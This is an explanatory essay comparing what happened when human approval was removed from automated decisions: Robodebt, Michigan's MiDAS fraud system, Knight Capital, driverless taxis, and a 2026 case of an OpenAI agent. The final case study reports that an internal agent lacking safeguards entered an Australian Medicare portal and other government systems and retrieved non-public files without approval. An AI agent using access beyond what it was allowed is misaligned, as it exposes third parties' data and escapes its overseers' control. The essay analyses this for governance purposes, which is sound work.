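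Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. The employer reported A$13,000 and gave the whole year as the period of employment. Averaging spreads that income evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, when they earned nothing in those fortnights.

From September 2016 the government sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers used to check in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

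In late 2014, lawyers in one of the two departments involved advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and wrongly said that the way of assessing income would not change. By December 2016, newspapers were widely reporting mistaken debts. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the scheme ran until November 2019. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017.

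According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It began refunding the money in 2020. In 2021 it settled a class action for about A$112 million more, which group members received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

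The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, made ministers and officials explain themselves in public and uncovered thousands of documents that the people suing had never seen. These documents supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved in June 2026. It includes about A$475 million in compensation for some 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most people from whom the government wrongly collected money can take A$1,750 without providing evidence. Others can ask for an individual assessment, including people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to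 them. The last payments should arrive by July 2028.

Nobody seriously doubted that the government was answerable for what its software did. Justice Jonathan Beach thought it would not have been difficult to hold the government liable for its officials, because they were employees doing their jobs. Proving what those officials knew was harder, and it took a royal commission to find the evidence.

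Few people faced consequences for Robodebt. SBS reports that a later inquiry found twelve public servants had breached their code of conduct, but named only the two former department heads. Taxpayers covered the cost, which The New Daily puts at more than A$2.4 billion. Robodebt was part of a wider package of measures that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

The Robodebt commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That explains the scale of the harm, because officers could never have checked 20,000 files a week. But a manual version of the scheme in 2015 had already relied on the tax office's figures when people did not respond. Officers who followed the averaging rule would have raised fewer debts, but those debts would still have been unlawful.

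### MiDAS

Michigan let software decide that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) started handling unemployment claims in October 2013. When it flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. The system made a finding of fraud if the person didn't return the questionnaire or ticked certain answers, according to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). Penalties could reach four times the overpayment.

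In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible and had not misled anyone, and it returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

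Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, after 22 months. A first review covered 22,427 of these cases and overturned 20,965, or 93% (Associated Press, 2017). The final review also covered cases that the computer had flagged and passed to an investigator. The figures come from the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

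| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The reversal rates therefore mostly measure false accusations of dishonesty, not overpayments that never happened.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped. But the agency did not choose the investigators' cases at random, so those cases may have been stronger or harder to begin with. Even with an investigator involved, nearly 10,000 findings were wrong. The investigators started from a computer-generated accusation, which makes automation bias likely.

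Appeals caught few of the errors because people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings: about 5,000 were appealed and almost 63,000 were not. Many people did not learn of the finding until the deadline to appeal had passed, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019, Justia).

It took the courts years to decide whom the victims could sue. One group sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in federal court. In 2019 an appeals court let part of the case proceed, but by 2023 only four plaintiffs and two of the employees were left. The two employees then won because of qualified immunity, which protects American officials unless they violated clearly established law. The four plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and no earlier case showed that this was too little. The court did not decide whether it was enough. Two of the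 contractors later paid the four plaintiffs a total of $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

Bauserman and others sued the agency itself in state court. In 2022, Michigan's highest court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless they have another adequate remedy. The court added that the state is responsible for its agents whether or not they were following official policy. The state settled for $20 million within months, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

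Many victims got no share of the settlement. Claimants had to act within six months of the state first taking their money, so the case excluded everyone who had lost money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). They could still get refunds if the agency reversed its finding, and by August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Michigan also restored human review in January 2017, when its governor signed a law banning fraud findings without human verification, the Associated Press (2017) reported. This may not have been enough by itself, because findings that involved an investigator were often wrong.

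### Knight Capital and the market access rule

No one approves individual orders at a modern stockbroker, because the software sends thousands in seconds. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which makes the broker responsible for controlling the risks of these orders. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block orders beyond set financial limits and orders that look like mistakes. It must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

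Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. In 2005 it moved a piece of code in its trading software, which broke an old function it no longer used but had not deleted. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the old function, which no longer registered when an order had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, according to the SEC (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million.

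Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified an error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also reviewed its controls, but it mostly listed them and checked that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the software malfunctioned.

Knight bore nearly all the losses itself. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so most of the firms that had traded with Knight kept their gains. As in *Quoine*, using a program did not excuse anyone from the trades it made. Outside investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with its competitor Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

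Knight also paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant, without admitting the SEC's findings. The SEC charged the firm but none of its employees. Under the market access rule, the SEC had to show only that the firm's controls were inadequate, not which programmer had been careless. That makes a violation much easier to prove than ordinary negligence. But the penalty does not compensate anyone, so if Knight's customers had borne the losses, they would have needed to bring their own claim.

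### Driverless cars

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the driver. A driverless taxi has no driver to charge or ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and let it go because their ticket forms had no option for a car without a driver.

Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which normally has 72 hours to pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. A 2017 Texas law instead treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law. Florida treats the driving system itself as the operator, even though software cannot pay a fine.

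These rules determine who is responsible for traffic offences. An injured person still has to sue for negligence or over a defective product, as with any other car. But the company can no longer blame a careless customer at the wheel, as Tesla did in *Benavides*.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to regulators left out the dragging. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise reportedly paid the woman $8 million to $12 million. It also paid state and federal authorities about $2.1 million in penalties, all for what it had told regulators rather than how the car drove. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

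There was no driver to blame, so attention went straight to Cruise. The company also had plenty of money, held recordings from the car and could lose its permits, so the woman was in a much better position than most people an AI agent might harm.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in deciding responsibility in advance. A car can be authorised as self-driving only if a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives as the "authorised self-driving entity". If nobody in the car has to be able to take over, a licensed operator also has duties. Regulators can fine these companies, make them put things right or withdraw their permission to operate. A company that hides safety information commits a crime.

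A person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They become responsible again if the car signals them to take over and they have enough time to do so. They also stay responsible for things like insuring the car. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

Under a 2018 law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to identify a programmer who was careless. The government does not plan to bring the 2024 Act fully into force until the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

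### OpenAI's agents in 2026

No comparable law covered the AI agent that got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The agent was an internal OpenAI system researching medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

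OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so presumably nobody had approved the step when the agent took it. Per-action approval would hardly be possible on that scale, since a billion approvals at 20 seconds each would take about 5.6 million hours.

OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' earlier activity because of the Hugging Face incident in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The 84 days before it told Australia fall into two parts:

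- From 18 June to 12 August (55 days), OpenAI apparently did not know.
- From 12 August to 10 September (29 days), it knew but had not told the Australian government.

It then sent an email to an inbox where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it the next day, but it took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but for much less than OpenAI was.

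According to Bot Mutiny, the agent had reached four government systems. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027. It also looked into whether OpenAI had broken the law, which may be hard to establish. Under Australia's criminal code, accessing restricted data is an offence only if the person intends to do it and knows they have no permission. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing, prosecutors would probably have to rely on the code's rules about a company's culture.

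It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the breach. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal information they hold, but the portal belonged to Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach. OpenAI knew about it but was the intruder. As of early December, Australia does not appear to have fined OpenAI or obtained compensation from it.

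US authorities, too, have so far mostly asked questions. Fifteen states want OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident, and California's lawsuit is only a few weeks old. OpenAI has had to explain a good deal, but no court has yet ruled on its liability.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What people no longer checked | How long it lasted or stayed hidden | Who paid | What decided that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
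| Robodebt | Whether each debt was real | Over 4 years | Recipients, then taxpayers | Class action over officials' conduct |
| MiDAS | Whether each person had committed fraud | 22 months | Claimants, then mostly the state | State constitution and a six-month time limit |
| Knight | Each order | 45 minutes | Knight and its investors | Trades stayed binding |
| Cruise | The driving | Less than two weeks until regulators knew of the dragging | Cruise | Settlement and reporting rules |
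| OpenAI and Medicare | An agent's steps in a test | 84 days until Australia was told | No known payment by OpenAI | Nothing yet |

Errors lasted longest where they cost the organisation nothing at first. Knight was losing its own money and noticed within the hour. In Australia and Michigan, each wrong debt looked like a success because it brought money in. The people who knew the debts were wrong were poor and had trouble reaching anyone by phone. A pharmacy would probably notice quickly if its agent gave too many refunds, but it might take much longer to notice if the agent wrongly refused them.

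We know about these cases because something went badly wrong. No royal commission investigates a firm that drops approval and has no trouble, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often removing approval leads to a scandal or how much harm it has caused.

When Robodebt removed officers, it also began treating the tax office's figures as proof, making recipients disprove debts, applying averaging automatically and going back several years. Any of these changes could have caused wrong debts even if an officer had handled every file. Michigan's rule that an unreturned questionnaire meant fraud was bad whether a person or a computer applied it.

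We also don't know how accurate the earlier reviewers were. Australian officers reviewed 20,000 files a year, but nobody seems to have measured how many they got wrong. Of these systems, only OpenAI's was an agent built on a language model. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, so they made the same mistake every time, while an agent's mistakes may be rarer and harder to predict.

A firm could learn more by running an experiment. The pharmacy could send a random half of its agent's proposed refunds to clerks, let the rest through without review, and compare the losses. Skipping review for strong medicines would be unethical, but the pharmacy could plant errors in the clerks' queue to see how many they catch.

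### What could replace approval

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It has four parts: limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework relies on per-action approval much less than version A of the pharmacy does. It advises firms to identify the points where a person must approve, such as actions that are high-stakes or impossible to undo, and to check that this approval still works as people get used to the agent.

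Firms should also decide who is responsible for what, among their own teams and between themselves and their suppliers, which helps a patient who wants to know whom to ask. But because the firms decide this themselves, they can put most of the responsibility on whichever of them has the least money. Under the British law on self-driving cars, regulators decide whether a company is fit to take responsibility. A similar rule for agents that release medicines would settle who is responsible for a medicine of the wrong strength before any are sent out.

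Limits on permissions are probably the most reliable substitute for approving each action, because they do not depend on anyone watching. The framework advises giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. Knight could have survived its bad code with a working limit on its total exposure. The pharmacy could block refunds above 100 euros and stop the agent from cancelling a clinic's order. But a cap on payments does not stop the agent from promising 400 euros in an email, and that promise may bind the pharmacy.

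Logs help explain what happened if someone reads them. OpenAI could reconstruct in August what its agent had done in June because it had kept records. Knight had 97 emails on the morning of its collapse but made no use of them. The framework therefore recommends continuous monitoring with alerts, so that software or a person can step in while the agent is still running.

A duty to report incidents would have only partly helped Australia. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of finding it, the government would have known by mid-August, about four weeks earlier than it did. It would still have gone the first 55 days without knowing. A reporting duty can also discourage a firm from looking for incidents, unless the firm must also monitor its agents.

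Audits work best on common errors. Michigan eventually found that 85% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 20 findings would have contained about 17 errors, so an audit would have revealed the problem in the first month instead of after 22 months. But if the pharmacy's agent picks the wrong strength once in 10,000 orders, a sample of 20 will almost certainly contain no errors, so the pharmacy needs an automatic check on every order.

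The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. It also recommended that agencies say in plain language when they use automation, let independent experts examine their rules, and give people a clear way to have a decision reviewed. Unlike Michigan's legislature, it did not ask for a person to verify every decision.

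A right to review is valuable, but the person who was harmed has to pursue it. In Michigan only about 7% appealed, even though most of the findings that stood were wrong. In Australia, people won at the tribunal, but the government carried on as before. In response, the commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important social security decisions and that officials keep track of them.

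Singapore's framework does not give an injured person a new right to compensation. The British rule on insurers is the only arrangement described here that was designed to get victims paid without a long search for somebody at fault, and it covers only cars.
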